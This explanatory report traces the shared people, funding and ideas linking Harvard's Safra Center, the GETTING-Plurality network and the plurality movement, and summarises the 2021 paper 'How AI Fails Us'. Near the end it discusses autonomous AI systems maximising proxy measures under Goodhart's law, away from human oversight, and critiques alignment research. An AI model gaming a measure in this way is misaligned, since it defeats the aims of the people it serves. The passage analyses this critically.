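# Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics and the Plurality Movement: Shared People, Papers and Ideas on Democratic AI

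## The organisations and the people they share

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics is a Harvard University centre for research and teaching on ethical questions in public life. In March 2023 it launched GETTING-Plurality, a research network on technology and democracy led by the political philosopher Danielle Allen, then the centre's director. The name stands for Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality. "Plurality" is also the name of a wider movement around the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. They use the word, roughly, for technology that helps people collaborate across social differences, and it is the title of their 2024 book.

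The movement has a foundation, an academic institute and a research group inside Microsoft, and it works closely with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that brings public input into AI development. A handful of people have held posts in several of these organisations. This overlap makes it easy to credit the Safra Center with work it had no part in, especially because GETTING-Plurality left the centre within two years of launching.

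### What each organisation does

The political theorist Dennis Thompson founded the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics in the 1980s. It runs fellowships, public lectures and programmes in ethics and civics teaching. It had 79 fellows in the 2022–23 academic year, according to its *2022-2023 Annual Report*.

GETTING-Plurality links philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, legal scholars and technologists, many of whom work outside Harvard. They study how democracies should govern new technology and how new technology could help democracies govern better. The network now belongs to the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which Allen directs at the Ash Center, part of the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. According to the lab's *Technology & Democracy* page, the network is at the centre of its technology work, which also includes papers on publicly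 owned AI and on the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

RadicalxChange is the movement's foundation. Weyl set it up as a nonprofit in 2018, after writing the book *Radical Markets* with the legal scholar Eric Posner. It develops new rules for voting, funding and ownership and tries them out with governments and community groups. Its best-known mechanism is quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on the same question costs more than the one before. The Colorado legislature and Nashville's metropolitan council are among the partners that have tried it. Jess Scully is now the foundation's executive director.

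Weyl's main post is at Microsoft, where he founded and leads the Plural Technology Collaboratory. The group studies digital identity, payment for the data that AI companies use, and software for public deliberation. It was previously called the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory, a name that reflected an earlier interest in blockchains. It is now part of Microsoft's Catalyst Lab, according to Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* page.

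The Plurality Institute is a separate nonprofit that Weyl co-founded and chairs. It serves academics and others who work on what they call plural technologies. It holds an annual conference and smaller workshops, and gives grants for new research. It existed by March 2023, when Harvard and Microsoft both named it as a partner.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) began in early 2023 with a white paper. Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang announced CIP on the Effective Altruism Forum as an incubator for new models of governing transformative technology. Siddarth, a political economist who had worked at Microsoft, is its executive director. Huang, a former research engineer at DeepMind, is secretary of the board. Wang was also a founder at the launch, but CIP's current team page gives only Siddarth and Huang the title of co-founder.

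### From the Safra Center to the Allen Lab

Allen directed the Safra Center from 2015 to 2023, and Weyl had worked with the centre before the network existed. He was co-chair and technical lead of its Rapid Response Task Force on Covid-19, according to an older Microsoft Research biography. In 2021 Allen, Weyl and Siddarth wrote *How AI Fails Us* with others. It is this circle's main joint paper on AI.

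GETTING-Plurality grew out of a white paper on the ethics of Web3, the attempt to rebuild internet services on blockchains. Woojin Lim, an undergraduate fellow who was a research assistant on the paper, recalled in the Safra Center's annual report that the project "evolved into" the network. The paper and the network were both projects of the Justice, Health & Democracy Impact Initiative, which the centre ran with the think tank New America and Brown University's School of Public Health. The initiative's other projects had little to do with technology, and included alternatives to sending police to people in crisis and guidance for geneticists on the concept of ancestry.

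Harvard and Microsoft coordinated their announcements. In its launch notice, *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, the Safra Center listed four areas of work: the ethics and governance of large generative models, new forms of digital ownership, technology strategy for public agencies and regulators, and better methods of public deliberation. It also named nine "impact partners" that would help turn research into practice. Four were Microsoft Research, RadicalxChange, the Plurality Institute and CIP. The other five, including a digital infrastructure project at the University of Massachusetts and the Open Society University Network, came from outside the plurality movement.

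On Microsoft's side, Weyl, Jain and colleagues named the Safra Center first among their outside collaborators in *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory*, and wrote that it was launching an "allied" initiative that same day. They described their own group as a relaunch prompted by GPT-4 and similar models, which they expected to make deception easier and more convincing. The Collaboratory's first projects included a consortium Allen had developed on "next-generation badging", a more flexible way of recording what students have learned. CIP and the Plurality Institute were to supply governance systems for the open online community helping to write the *Plurality* book. By 3 April, the Edmond J. Safra Foundation's *News of the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics* (2023) had also reported the Harvard initiative.

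Accounts differ on who started the network. On his own website, Weyl calls himself the founder of GETTING-Plurality, the Collaboratory, the Plurality Institute and RadicalxChange. The Safra Center's launch notice lists Allen as leader and Weyl among a group of senior advisors, fellows and researchers, with the political scientist Allison Stanger and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Both accounts could be true if Weyl helped to conceive a network that Allen then ran. But neither the launch notice nor the Allen Lab's member list describes him as a founder, and the notice is the better evidence of who was in charge because the host institution wrote it at the time.

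The network's time at the Safra Center was short. Eric Beerbohm, a political theorist in Harvard's government department, succeeded Allen as director on 1 July 2023. Over the following academic year the centre closed the Justice, Health & Democracy Impact Initiative and, in the words of the centre's *Annual Report 2023-2024*, "offboarded" each of the initiative's projects to a new setting. Allen's civics education project moved that year, partly to Harvard's Graduate School of Education and partly to a new nonprofit.

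GETTING-Plurality's own move probably took place in the academic year 2023–24, though no dated announcement of it has been found. The Harvard Crimson (2023) was already describing Allen as director of the Allen Lab in November 2023, and Stanger became co-director of the network in February 2024. The Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024), a report of a panel discussion held before the November vote, calls GETTING-Plurality a project of the Allen Lab.

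Beerbohm has turned the Safra Center towards civil discourse, on which he also advises Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The centre's largest new programme in his first year trained 27 residential tutors and proctors to lead student discussions of contested moral questions. The theme has lasted, and the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing the 2025-26 Fellows-in-Residence, Civil Discourse Fellows, and Graduate Fellows* (2025) has a separate category of fellowship for it. The centre continued to work on AI, but for a different audience. In June 2024 it held a forum on AI ethics for company directors, reasoning that boards could develop sound practice while regulators were still catching up. This is quite different from GETTING-Plurality's interest in public deliberation and shared ownership.

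The Safra Center and the network have no visible institutional tie today, but some personal ties outlasted the move. In 2023–24 Allen was still one of the centre's many faculty associates, and the philosopher Mathias Risse, a member of GETTING-Plurality, sat on its faculty committee. Paulo Carvão, one of the 27 discussion leaders, is on a fuller version of the roster that the Allen Lab has published. Such connections are common between neighbouring parts of a university and do not amount to a joint programme.

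### How the organisations are connected

Some links among the remaining organisations are much stronger than others. A partner listing involves little commitment. A board member has some say over an organisation's direction, a person with posts at two organisations divides their working time between them, and a joint paper produces a text that others can read.

Partner lists are the most plentiful evidence of ties between the organisations, but also the weakest. Harvard named RadicalxChange as an impact partner in 2023, but no part of Harvard is among the 17 bodies that RadicalxChange now lists under "Who we work with", which range from the Colorado General Assembly to an association of Indonesian news outlets. Lists also tend to be copied without being updated. The MINT Lab, a philosophy research group, has a page called *GETTING-Plurality Research Network* that gives the Allen Lab as the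 network's new home and then repeats the nine partners from the original launch notice. The link with Microsoft is better attested because each side names the other. Microsoft Research still lists GETTING-Plurality among the Collaboratory's outside collaborators, along with RadicalxChange, CIP and the Plurality Institute.

Allen has held seats on two of the movement's governing bodies. She was on RadicalxChange's board by February 2022, a year before the Harvard launch. The foundation now names six board members, including Weyl, Tang and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Allen is not among them, but the foundation does not say the list is complete. At the Plurality Institute, she belonged to a steering group with Weyl, Tang, the Chicago sociologist James Evans and the Berkeley computer scientist Michael Jordan. She may have left the group since, because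 the institute's page still calls her director of the Safra Center and uses the Collaboratory's old name, so it probably dates from about the time of the launch.

Siddarth is the clearest example of someone who held posts on both sides at once. The *Journal of Democracy*'s *Divya Siddarth* biography describes her as director of CIP while also holding a position at GETTING-Plurality. She no longer holds both, as the Allen Lab now lists Siddarth and Huang as alumni, and CIP's site lists Siddarth's time at the Safra Center among her past roles, along with AI and Democracy lead at the UK's AI Safety Institute. Shrey Jain, who co-wrote Microsoft's announcement of the Collaboratory, is also among the network's alumni.

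Weyl's double role has lasted longer, at least formally. The Allen Lab lists him as a current member, and his older Microsoft biography called him senior advisor to Harvard's network. The current biography, Microsoft Research's *E. Glen Weyl*, mentions the Collaboratory, RadicalxChange, the Plurality Institute and a newer network on faith, family and technology, but not Harvard's network. The omission may be for brevity, but it suggests that the Harvard role now takes up little of his time.

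Joint papers show that people worked together, though not necessarily that their institutions did. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), since retitled *Community by Design*, proposes redesigning social media to show people what different communities agree on. Its six authors include Tang, as well as Weyl and Luke Thorburn, whom the Harvard roster lists as members, and Siddarth, whom it lists as an alumna. The authors thank two more network members, Puja Ohlhaver and Manon Revel, in the acknowledgements. The Harvard network helped to connect these people, but this is not a Harvard paper, because none of the six gave a Harvard affiliation. Weyl listed Microsoft, Thorburn King's College London, Siddarth CIP and Tang the Project Liberty Institute. The Allen Lab is more closely connected to two articles on reforming the platform liability law, which its senior fellow Stanger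 wrote with Tang and the Microsoft technologist Jaron Lanier.

More recent work suggests that the movement no longer depends on Harvard for its joint projects. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White 2026) argues for large investments in preparing institutions to absorb AI. A coalition of 23 people contributed to the essay, but none of its three named authors is from Harvard. Weyl and White work at Microsoft, and Evans is on the Plurality Institute's steering group. RadicalxChange held a public discussion of the essay in August 2026.

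Nine people account for much of the overlap.

| Person | Place in GETTING-Plurality | Posts and joint work elsewhere in the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Danielle Allen | Leader since the launch | RadicalxChange board by February 2022, not among the members now named; Plurality Institute steering group, present status unclear |
| Glen Weyl | Member | Founder and research lead of Microsoft's Collaboratory; founder and board member of RadicalxChange; co-founder and chair of the Plurality Institute |
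| Audrey Tang | Not on the roster | RadicalxChange board; CIP senior research fellow; Plurality Institute steering group, on the same old page as Allen |
| Divya Siddarth | Alumna | Co-founder and executive director of CIP; formerly at Microsoft |
| Saffron Huang | Alumna | Co-founder and board secretary of CIP |
| Zoë Hitzig | Alumna | No current post found; the roster gives OpenAI as her employer |
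| Shrey Jain | Alumnus | Microsoft Research, according to the roster; co-wrote the Collaboratory's announcement |
| Puja Ohlhaver | Member | Wrote a 2022 paper on Web3 with Weyl and Buterin |
| Luke Thorburn | Graduate student member | Wrote *Prosocial Media* with Weyl, Siddarth, Tang and others |

Some of the Harvard entries may be out of date, because the Allen Lab does not always update its roster. The roster still lists Stanger under the network's leadership, although the dates beside her name give January 2026 as the end of her co-directorship. The employers it lists for Hitzig and Jain could also be outdated.

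### Money

Only one financial link between these organisations is on record. The Safra Center named Microsoft Research among its primary benefactors for 2022–23, the year it launched the network. It also named the accounting and consulting firm EY, a founding partner of the Collaboratory. Neither was on the list in the following year's report. The timing is consistent with support for GETTING-Plurality or for the Web3 paper that preceded it, but the centre did not publish the amounts or purposes, and either contribution may have been for something else. The centre reported nearly $1 million in new funding for the whole Justice, Health & Democracy Impact Initiative in 2022–23, but gave no figure for the initiative's technology work.

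There are no known grants between the Harvard network and RadicalxChange, CIP or the Plurality Institute, although the institute funds research in the same field.

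## What plurality means to Allen, Weyl and Tang

The people who moved between these organisations also share a set of ideas. Weyl and Tang set them out most fully in their 2024 book, *Plurality*, and based part of their definition on Allen's work. In the chapter *What is ⿻?*, they divide plurality into three parts and link each to one thinker.

The descriptive part comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote in 1958 that "men, not Man, live on the earth". Weyl and Tang take this to mean that a society consists of overlapping groups, rather than separate individuals or a single whole, and that people get their identities from the particular mix of groups they belong to. The normative part, from Allen, is that difference between groups is like fuel, which can explode into conflict or drive progress, and that societies do well largely to the extent that they use it to drive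 progress. The prescriptive part, from Tang, is that digital technology should supply the engines that put this fuel to use. Tang has used "Plurality" as the name of a technological agenda since 2016, and the Mandarin word in Tang's former ministerial title, *shuwei*, means both "digital" and "plural".

Weyl and Tang define plurality in opposition to what they call "monist atomism", the assumption that the social world contains only individuals and the whole they add up to. They see this assumption in both libertarianism, which gives most authority to the individual, and technocracy, which gives most to the whole.

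A reader can accept the first part of the definition and reject the other two. The fact that people belong to overlapping groups does not show that difference produces progress, and even if it does, better software may not be the best way to benefit from it. The Harvard network had a chance to discuss these questions at a *GETTING-Plurality* workshop, as the Ash Center's notice lists this chapter among three from the book for discussion.

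### Allen's connected society

Allen's part of the definition is about social ties and has little to do with computers. In *Toward a Connected Society*, Allen (2017) used a distinction from sociology between bonding and bridging ties. Bonding ties join relatives, close friends and people of similar background. Bridging ties, which are usually weaker, join people across lines such as race, class, age and religion. In a connected society, bridging ties form at a high rate.

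In Allen's account, people keep their own cultures and bonding ties instead of assimilating, and the country becomes a "community of communities". Allen placed the burden of change on institutions, which should give every community several overlapping routes to the others. Allen also wrote that more egalitarian societies are generally more connected and that connection itself has an equalising effect.

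In *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies*, Allen, Frankel and colleagues (2023) suggested that when many ties cross a social divide, people on one side are less likely to dominate those on the other. They also described a connected society as one in which people choose many of their associates but must regularly share power with others they did not choose.

Allen's practical proposals are mostly physical and institutional. A Democracy Journal review of a later book by Allen lists mixed-income housing, better transport between rural and urban areas, and schools and organisations that bring social classes together. Weyl and Tang contributed the idea that algorithms could serve a similar purpose.

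### Weyl's two kinds of pluralism

Weyl (2022) wrote that *Why I Am a Pluralist* owed most to what he had learned from three fellow members of RadicalxChange's board, including Allen and Tang. He defined pluralism as a philosophy that supports many different social groups and cooperation between them, and used "Plurality" only for technology that serves this end.

Institutional pluralism is the view that groups matter in themselves, not only because they serve their members' interests, and that no one group, such as the nation, should come before all the rest. Weyl's examples include the American Senate, which represents states, and the Lebanese system of dividing offices between religious communities. He admitted that the tradition has an ugly side. The statistician Corrado Gini led the design of a system of representation by industry that replaced Italy's parliament under Mussolini. Weyl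 therefore added three conditions: the set of groups must be able to change, groups must answer to their members, and they must seek to cooperate with one another.

Epistemic pluralism is the same attitude applied to knowledge. Weyl, once an Esperanto enthusiast, doubts that there could be one best language or one best academic field. Economics starts from scarce private goods and rational individuals, while sociology starts from collective goods and shared meanings. He would let such fields keep diverging and invest in bringing them together on particular problems, without expecting a single theory to replace them.

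From these two views Weyl drew five principles, which he applied to institutions and schools of thought alike.

- Recognition: groups have a standing beyond the sum of their members.
- Subsidiarity: a group controls the matters that mainly concern it, and broader bodies deal mostly with relations between groups.
- Neutrality: groups deal with each other under rules that nearly all of them accept as favouring nobody.
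- Cooperation across diversity: a proposal deserves more weight if its support comes from a range of groups, even when the individual levels of support are the same.
- Adaptation: the list of recognised groups changes as society changes.

Weyl expected other pluralists to dispute neutrality and adaptation most, since many of them, especially conservatives, prefer a fixed set of groups. Cooperation across diversity is the principle with the most direct consequences for voting. Weyl sketched seven arguments for it, one of which starts from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which holds that if many people judge a question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority will probably be right. But members of the same political tribe tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two tribes is better evidence than the same amount of agreement within one. Weyl did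 not offer these arguments as full proofs, and this one works only if errors are more alike within groups than between them.

### Diversity, decentralisation and majority rule

Plurality requires bridging ties between groups as well as diversity. A highly diverse city can still be segregated, with few such ties. Vitalik Buterin's *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) draws a similar contrast between plurality and libertarian schemes under which each community lives by its own values and leaves the others alone. Weyl and Tang want institutions that produce cooperation between communities, and they expect each person to belong to several at once.

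In a 2023 paper with four co-authors, Allen and Weyl warn that a decentralised network can still produce division and infighting, and can leave power concentrated. For example, on a blockchain that gives one vote per coin, the richest holders are in charge however many computers maintain the records. Weyl would instead give power to overlapping communities, with each decision made at the level it concerns.

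Majority rule counts people equally regardless of how strongly they feel, so a mildly interested majority can override a minority with a great deal at stake. Posner and Weyl proposed quadratic voting as a remedy in *Voting Squared*. Majority rule also doesn't account for whether a proposal's supporters all belong to the same group, a problem bridging addresses.

### A worked example

Under quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on a question costs *n*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. A person who spends a million credits therefore gets 1,000 votes, enough to tie with a thousand opponents who spend one credit each. If every vote cost one credit, the single spender would win by a million votes to a thousand.

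The rule works well only if people act separately. If the big spender divides the million credits among 100 friends who all vote the same way, each friend can buy 100 votes with 10,000 credits. Together they cast 10,000 votes, ten times as many as before. Close-knit groups can gain a similar advantage without cheating, because their members already care about each other's interests.

Bridging corrects for this by giving less weight to support from people who are alike. One simple method is to take the square root of the number of supporters in each group and add the results.

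| Supporters | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in one group | √100 | 10 |
| 150 in one group | √150 | about 12.2 |
| 50 in each of two groups | √50 + √50 | about 14.1 |
| 25 in each of four groups | √25 × 4 | 20 |

A proposal with 100 supporters split evenly between two groups thus beats one with 150 supporters in a single group. The single group would need 200 supporters to tie.

The square root comes from 1946 work by Lionel Penrose. When people vote independently, their votes largely cancel out, so a bloc of 100 votes has about as much chance of deciding the result as 10,000 separate voters. Penrose concluded that a delegation that votes as a bloc should have votes in proportion to the square root of the population it represents. As Weyl acknowledged, real groups fall somewhere between a perfect bloc and a set of independent voters, so the square root is only a rough correction.

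The table is an illustration, and working systems use other formulas. Polis, an online discussion tool used in Taiwan, scores a statement by multiplying its support in different opinion groups, so 90% support in one group and 10% in another gives 0.09, while 50% in both gives 0.25. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, places raters on a single political spectrum and identifies notes that are rated well after adjusting for the raters' positions.

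All of these results depend on how people are divided into groups. The 100 people in the first row would score 14.1 if they were counted as two groups of 50. In countries that share power between religious or linguistic communities, a constitution or political settlement defines the groups. On a social media platform, the company's engineers would define them by choosing the data and the method for sorting users. Weyl's neutrality principle requires broad consent to the rules, but it does not specify who would settle a dispute over them.

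Buterin has proposed inferring the groups from the votes. Under his pairwise scheme, every pair of voters shares one vote, which is divided among the issues they agree on. He gives an example with five voters, three of whom agree on almost everything and vote yes on one issue. The other two agree only on voting no. The no side wins because its one pair puts a whole vote on the issue, while the three pairs on the yes side put only 11/12 of a vote on it in total. This removes the need for an official list of groups, but someone still has to choose which issues are on the ballot.

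### Three joint papers

Members of this circle have applied these ideas to blockchains, private communication and social media. Allen, Weyl and Siddarth wrote *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies*, the Web3 white paper from which the Harvard network grew, with three current or former Safra Center fellows, Joshua Simons, Eli Frankel and Woojin Lim. They wanted to encourage experiments with blockchains and decentralised social networks while protecting the public. They took their main principle, "prudent vigilance", from an American presidential commission's 2010 report on synthetic biology. The principle falls between banning a technology until its makers prove it safe and permitting it until critics prove it harmful. They wanted developers to state and justify their goals, set up oversight of each experiment, publish the results, including failures, and work with public authorities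 on democratic control.

They also compared the slogans of blockchain developers with the values of what they call "plurality or power-sharing liberalism", and found that they often match poorly. For example, developers praise "trustlessness", meaning that users need not rely on anyone's good faith. This resembles freedom from domination, but a perfectly trustless system could still operate in a society full of exploitation, and people have good reason to want some institutions they can trust. This paper is the closest of the three to Allen's political philosophy, and it proposes a way to govern experiments but no new voting rule.

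*Plural Publics* (Jain, Siddarth and Weyl, 2023) argues that debates about data usually treat information as either private or public, and so miss the groups in between. It defines a "public" as a digital channel whose members know the context of what they say to each other, and know that the others know it too. The internet weakens such groups because anyone can copy a message out of context. Generative AI makes this worse, and the paper cites scammers who use voice clips posted online to imitate a victim's relatives.

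Jain and colleagues discuss one remedy, a digital signature that convinces only the intended recipient. If the recipient forwards the message, outsiders have no proof that it is genuine. They also consider disappearing messages, identity certificates and encryption, but say that none of these is necessary or sufficient, and that criminals could also use them. They argue that authoritarian rulers can tolerate individual privacy but are more afraid of people who organise out of sight. None of the three gave a Harvard affiliation, but the paper appeared under the Safra Center's Justice, Health & Democracy initiative, and Microsoft described it as published with its partners at GETTING-Plurality.

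*Prosocial Media* (2025) comes closest to the worked example. Weyl, Thorburn, Siddarth and Tang wrote it with Emillie de Keulenaar of the University of Groningen and Jacob Mchangama of Vanderbilt University. They propose that a platform identify communities from users' stated affiliations and reactions to posts, then label each post to show how it is received in each of the user's communities. A Republican might see that a post has wide support among Republicans but divides Americans as a whole. The platform would promote posts that unite a community, along with a fair selection of the opposing views within it. When scoring a post, it would give additional support from one subgroup less weight than support from several. Communities would pay to have such posts shown to their members, which would reduce the platform's dependence on advertising.

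The paper calls its design speculative and untested. It leaves open whether software can identify communities accurately enough and whether communities would pay. It also notes that stronger communities are not always good. In Weimar Germany, the Nazi party tended to consolidate power fastest in regions with a denser social life. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, lists the paper under GETTING-Plurality, although it is not a Harvard paper.

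### Objections

Weyl himself raised several objections to pluralism, including that it is underspecified. If many different rules count as plural, it is unclear what pluralists stand for, and technical experts could write supposedly neutral rules that serve their own interests. Weyl responded with the hope that rules designed for one model of society would also work well in others, so that pluralists could agree on a small family of rules and argue only about which to use where. Two years later, Buterin still described the ideal rule for handling coordinated voters as an open research problem.

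Buterin, who sits on RadicalxChange's board and contributed to the *Plurality* book, also doubts that plurality is a single idea. He distinguishes the claim that "creating healthy connections between people is very important" from the claim that voting rules should take those connections into account. The criticism is a good one, because Allen's connected society does not imply a square-root voting rule. The two may even conflict, since Allen wants to protect bonding ties and the rule reduces the voting weight of people who have them.

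If close ties reduce a group's influence, its members have a reason to hide them. In the worked example, 100 allies who posed as 100 unconnected groups would raise their score from 10 to 100. Weyl answered that a good system would also reward people for their standing in a community, so that members who hid a tie would lose some of that reward. He compared this to a property tax in which owners set their property's taxable value themselves but must sell to anyone who offers that price. Owners who set a low value pay less tax but risk losing the property.

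The reply is reasonable for people with a real reputation to lose, but much less so for fake accounts, which have none. Buterin expects political campaigns to pose as unconnected supporters, as they have long done, and to use bots if an algorithm uses social media posts to judge who is independent. His pairwise scheme would give each identical account very little weight, but he concedes that in its funding version the money an attacker can extract still grows with the square of the number of accounts.

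Buterin also complains that Weyl and Tang have no real notion of better and worse ideas, only of gaining more by combining more perspectives. Two groups can agree on a popular error as easily as on a truth. He suggests pairing plural methods with prediction markets, where people lose money when they are wrong.

Weyl thought the most serious challenge might be legitimacy, because voters may not accept a result they cannot work out for themselves. He conceded that designers would have to give up some accuracy for simplicity. But he pointed out that the American constitution must also have seemed opaque at first, and that people already rely on blockchain protocols and statistical methods they do not understand. The comparison with blockchains is weak, since investors can choose whether to buy a cryptocurrency, while citizens are bound by the result of an election. Community Notes is better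 evidence for Weyl's side, because it uses a bridging algorithm on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, although the algorithm only determines which notes appear under posts.

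## How AI Fails Us: the argument of the 2021 joint paper

Before the *Plurality* book came out, members of this circle had applied their distrust of central authority to the AI industry. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that the leading companies were wrong to aim for machines that work without people and outperform them. It called for research money to go to technology that helps people work together.

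Allen was the only one of the seven authors with a Harvard affiliation. Siddarth and Weyl each listed the RadicalxChange Foundation and Microsoft as affiliations, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social costs of AI, listed the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research. The others were the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, Evans of Chicago and Jordan of Berkeley. *How AI Fails Us* acknowledges that Microsoft was also funding OpenAI, one of the paper's main targets. The seven thanked Tang for comments, along with Allan Dafoe and Andrew Critch, who work on the risks of advanced AI.

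"How AI Fails Us" appeared in December 2021 in a series from the Safra Center's Justice, Health & Democracy Impact Initiative and the Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. The Carr Center's listing dates it April 2022. The GETTING-Plurality network did not exist on either date, so the paper can be credited in part to the Safra Center but not to the network.

### What the authors opposed and what they wanted

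"How AI Fails Us" criticizes what it calls "actually existing AI", a name modeled on "actually existing socialism", the phrase for socialist states as they were in practice. It bases its description on the companies' own statements. OpenAI wanted "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted to "solve intelligence", and Yann LeCun of Facebook wanted "human-level AI". The paper calls its alternative digital plurality, and gives each vision three commitments.

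| Actually existing AI | Digital plurality |
|---|---|
| Human competition: judge progress by matching, then beating, human abilities | Complementarity: build technology that works with people and institutions instead of replacing them |
| Autonomy: build machines that need no human input or oversight | Participation: help people deliberate about goals as well as reach them |
| Centralisation: leave money and decisions to a small group of engineers | Mutualism: let many decentralised technologies develop together and build on one another |

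"How AI Fails Us" describes centralisation as a practical result of the other two commitments, not a goal of the companies. The paper does not object to particular techniques such as deep learning. It praises AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, because computers were already better than people at that task and the results help medical researchers. It avoids making artificial general intelligence (AGI) its target, on the grounds that the idea is too poorly defined to oppose.

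### Whether intelligence is social

"How AI Fails Us" bases its whole argument on the claim that intelligence belongs mainly to societies and cultures rather than to individual minds. It cites research on cultural evolution which found that anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly until they had institutions for sharing and storing knowledge. It also draws on the work of psychologists who trace human reasoning to social interaction.

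The third argument in "How AI Fails Us" is about computation. Recording a student's preferences over every possible timetable for one semester would take more storage than all the world's computers have. Any system with limited resources should therefore gain more by communicating with others than by working alone. The paper concludes from this that machines with anything like human intelligence would depend on "interdependence, sociality, and collective memory, not autonomy", and it calls the industry's vision theoretically implausible.

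But an ability learned from many people can still belong to one individual. A mathematician learns from thousands of predecessors and can then prove a theorem alone. Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, and by late 2026 they had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Acemoglu accepts much of this. In an August interview (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*), he said that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", a machine that merely produces plausible text. He called the way AI now proves theorems "really great".

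The authors could reply that training data is a form of collective memory, and that the word "autonomous" hides the people who write, label and correct it. This is true, and it supports their demand that these people get credit and payment. But it does not show that autonomous systems will be weak, and events have contradicted the paper on that point.

### Human parity and jobs

"How AI Fails Us" argues on economic grounds that companies that try to match human performance will build substitutes for workers and neglect tools that would let people do new things. Most of the evidence comes from Acemoglu's work with the economist Pascual Restrepo. They divide technology's effect on labour's share of output into displacement, when machines take over tasks, and reinstatement, when technology creates new tasks for people. In the United States the two roughly balanced between 1947 and 1987. Displacement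 then exceeded reinstatement, and labour's share fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation.

"How AI Fails Us" explains in a footnote why human parity would be an especially bad target. A machine far worse than a person at some task replaces nobody, and once a machine is far better, further improvement eliminates few additional jobs. Most substitution happens when machines perform about as well as people, and at that point the firm may gain little from switching while the worker may lose a lot.

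The weakness of the evidence is that this automation did not use modern AI. *How AI Fails Us* admits this, but connects the two by tracing industrial robots to AI research in the 1980s. It also names other causes of the change, including market power and weaker regulation. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar complaint about a newspaper article by Acemoglu. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, he followed the article's links on job losses from AI and judged that none supported its claim. As late as August 2026, Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed.

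Another objection is that governments could let machines replace workers and share out the profits. The authors replied that they favoured progressive taxes and a strong safety net, but did not believe promises of future redistribution from companies that were doing little to spread power or income at the time. They argued that the basic incomes politicians had proposed would offset only a small part of the shift of income to owners. Where a few firms dominated a market, they could also take back some of the money by raising prices.

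*How AI Fails Us* predicted that replacing people would bring rapidly diminishing returns to productivity, which is still in dispute. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by only about 0.55% over ten years, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, expects much larger gains. Acemoglu's forecast depends partly on his view that models remain poor at complex professional work, which faster progress could overturn.

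If AI automates so few tasks, it may not displace many workers. According to Bloomberg's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), Acemoglu mainly fears "so-so automation", which lets firms cut jobs without becoming much more productive. Self-checkout machines are the standard example.

### Goodhart's law and alignment research

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines try to maximise it. "How AI Fails Us" argues that autonomous systems with ambitious goals are especially prone to this, because nobody is there to notice when the measure no longer matches the real aim. Its main example is social media, where platforms maximised clicks and time spent. The results included polarisation and, at the extreme, Facebook's contribution to the genocide in Myanmar.

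"How AI Fails Us" puts part of the blame for this on the habit of turning complicated questions into optimisation problems. Some critics would blame the profit motive, but the paper argues that this does not fully explain the problem, because clicks are a poor measure even of profit. They correlate only weakly with customer satisfaction or the intention to return. The paper adds that cryptocurrency firms are at least as profit-driven but cause different harms, such as hacking and speculative attacks.

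For the same reasons, "How AI Fails Us" criticises alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The paper argues that the field is contradictory because the AI programme it serves calls for powerful machines that are independent of humans, yet treats such machines as the greatest long-term danger. It favours limited systems that stay embedded in human institutions. It also argues that companies that want to align AI with human values should first align their own development process with the norms, laws and politics that express those values.

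"How AI Fails Us" credits Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, with a better approach, in which machines remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people. It points out that such machines would be much less autonomous. The paper also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, on the grounds that intelligence is not a single quantity. That is not enough to reject the thesis, because a system could be good at many tasks and pursue a harmful goal even if no single scale measured its intelligence.

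Limited systems are probably safer, but companies have kept building autonomous ones. If they will do so anyway, someone has to work out how to control the results, and "How AI Fails Us" offers little on that. Goodhart's law also applies to the paper's own proposals. The paper calls for companies to measure and report how far each technology concentrates wealth and power, but companies could learn to game those figures.

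Alexander's main objection to Acemoglu's article was that harm from AI today is no reason to dismiss danger later. That objection applies less well to "How AI Fails Us", which predicts that present harms will get worse and calls the long-term futures dangerous. "How AI Fails Us" disagrees with alignment researchers mainly about the remedy.

### Concentration of power

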